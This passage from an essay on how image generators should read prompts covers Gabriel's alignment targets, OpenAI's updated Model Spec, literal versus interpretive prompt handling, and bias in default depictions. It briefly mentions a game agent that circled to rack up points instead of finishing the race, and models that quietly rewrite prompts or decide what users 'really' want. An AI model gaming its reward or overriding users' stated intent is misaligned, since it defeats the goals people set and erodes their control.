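| Informed preferences | Whoever the owner would choose after learning how customers react | A well-informed person can still have harmful aims |
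| Interest | Whoever would do the owner the most good | What benefits one person may wrong another |
| Values | Someone chosen under a moral principle, such as not misleading the public | People disagree about the principles and about who should pick them |

The classic warning about the first option is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Gabriel also mentions a boat-racing game in which a computer player trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

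Revealed preferences have another problem that matters for pictures of people. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to want less. The man from the Indian city hoped for one or two pictures in 50. A system that learned from the pictures users like him accepted might treat them as content with very little.

Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the six, so that people direct the system within limits that protect others. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) takes a broadly similar approach. It names faithfulness to human intent as the first of five values, alongside harm minimization, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within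 them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both extremes. It says that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate, but one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines their agency. If a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can say so, but it should not treat its prediction that they will change their mind as a decision they have already made. In Gabriel's terms, the model may help people form an informed preference but may not act on one they have yet to form.

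This is a policy for how the models should behave, and OpenAI admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for difficult cases.

### Literal obedience and interpretation

The best argument for literal obedience is that users can learn how it works. If a system draws what the words state and adds as little as possible, an owner who gets the wrong customer knows to describe the right one. If the system works from a guess about what the owner meant, a new word may also change that guess, and with it parts of the picture that were fine. A literal system also gives a company less room to pursue its own aims, because outsiders can check a picture against a prompt but not against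 the system's guess about the user. In Jahani and colleagues' copying task, hidden rewriting of prompts erased more than half of the better model's advantage, which supports the argument for literal obedience.

The case for interpreting prompts is equally practical. People routinely write things they don't mean literally, such as "a waterfall of hair", and leave out whatever seems obvious. Gabriel reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that AI systems should not follow instructions in an extremely literal way. Obeying the prompt also cannot determine the customer's face, so even a "literal" generator needs another rule for filling the gaps. In practice, generators have usually filled them from their training data, and Balestri's figures show how far from neutral the result can be.

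Suppose the café owner mentioned earlier in the conversation that most of the customers are retired. A system that used only the words "a typical customer enjoying our tea" would probably draw a white adult of about 30, if it had defaults like those of the two models Balestri tested. That picture would be wrong even on a literal reading, because "typical" refers to this café's customers, and the system needs the earlier context to know who they are.

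A system that interprets the request could go wrong in a different way. It might use the earlier remark and draw someone retired, or it might draw an attractive young person because menus usually feature them. The second choice replaces what this owner wrote with what owners in general tend to like. The owner might be pleased with the picture, but the word "typical" would have had no effect on it.

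So a system can use interpretation to work out what the words refer to and literal obedience to avoid overruling them afterwards, since each is better at that task. Neither helps the owner notice a wrong assumption, but a short note would, such as "I drew an older customer because you said most of yours are retired." Reading this takes less effort than answering a clarifying question, and an owner who hopes to attract students can correct the assumption at once.

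### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about facts. Researchers could ask users to write down privately what they want, then randomly assign them to a literal system, one that rewrites prompts without telling the user, or one that rewrites prompts and lists its assumptions. Users would predict the main features of each picture before it appeared. If literal systems are more predictable, their users should predict better. Comparing the pictures with the private descriptions would show which system came closest to what people wanted. The answer may well differ between users with a finished picture in mind and users with only a rough idea, so the study would need both.

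OpenAI and Google could also settle the question Balestri had to leave open by running their own models with and without any hidden prompt rewriting and publishing how the default person changes.

Research can measure what users want, but choosing a default also means choosing between a higher average and a fairer spread of disappointments, which is a moral decision. Suppose 70% of the people who type a certain prompt want one kind of person in the picture and 30% want another. A system that always draws the more popular kind satisfies 70% of users but fails the same 30% every time. A system that chooses at random in those proportions satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but everyone sometimes gets what they want. With four random pictures per prompt, a user in the minority would find at least one suitable picture 76% of the time, but would have to look through all four.

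Generated content also affects people other than the user who wrote the prompt. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user's preferences or other people's too. The café owner may be happy with a menu that shows only young, white customers, while some people who read it conclude that the café isn't for them. Measuring the owner's satisfaction more accurately would not show how much weight developers should give those readers.

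A company can write its answer down, but no document covers every case, so the model has to fill gaps in the rules as well as in the prompt. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gave text models 300,000 scenarios and measured how far each response favoured particular values. In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly, though a single odd model is enough to create a disagreement. In more than 70,000, behaviour diverged substantially across most of the models, and the study links such cases to problems in OpenAI's Spec as it then stood.

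Gabriel argues that because people hold different reasonable beliefs about value, the task is to find a fair way to choose principles, not to identify the one true moral theory. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Spec, but the company still writes the document.
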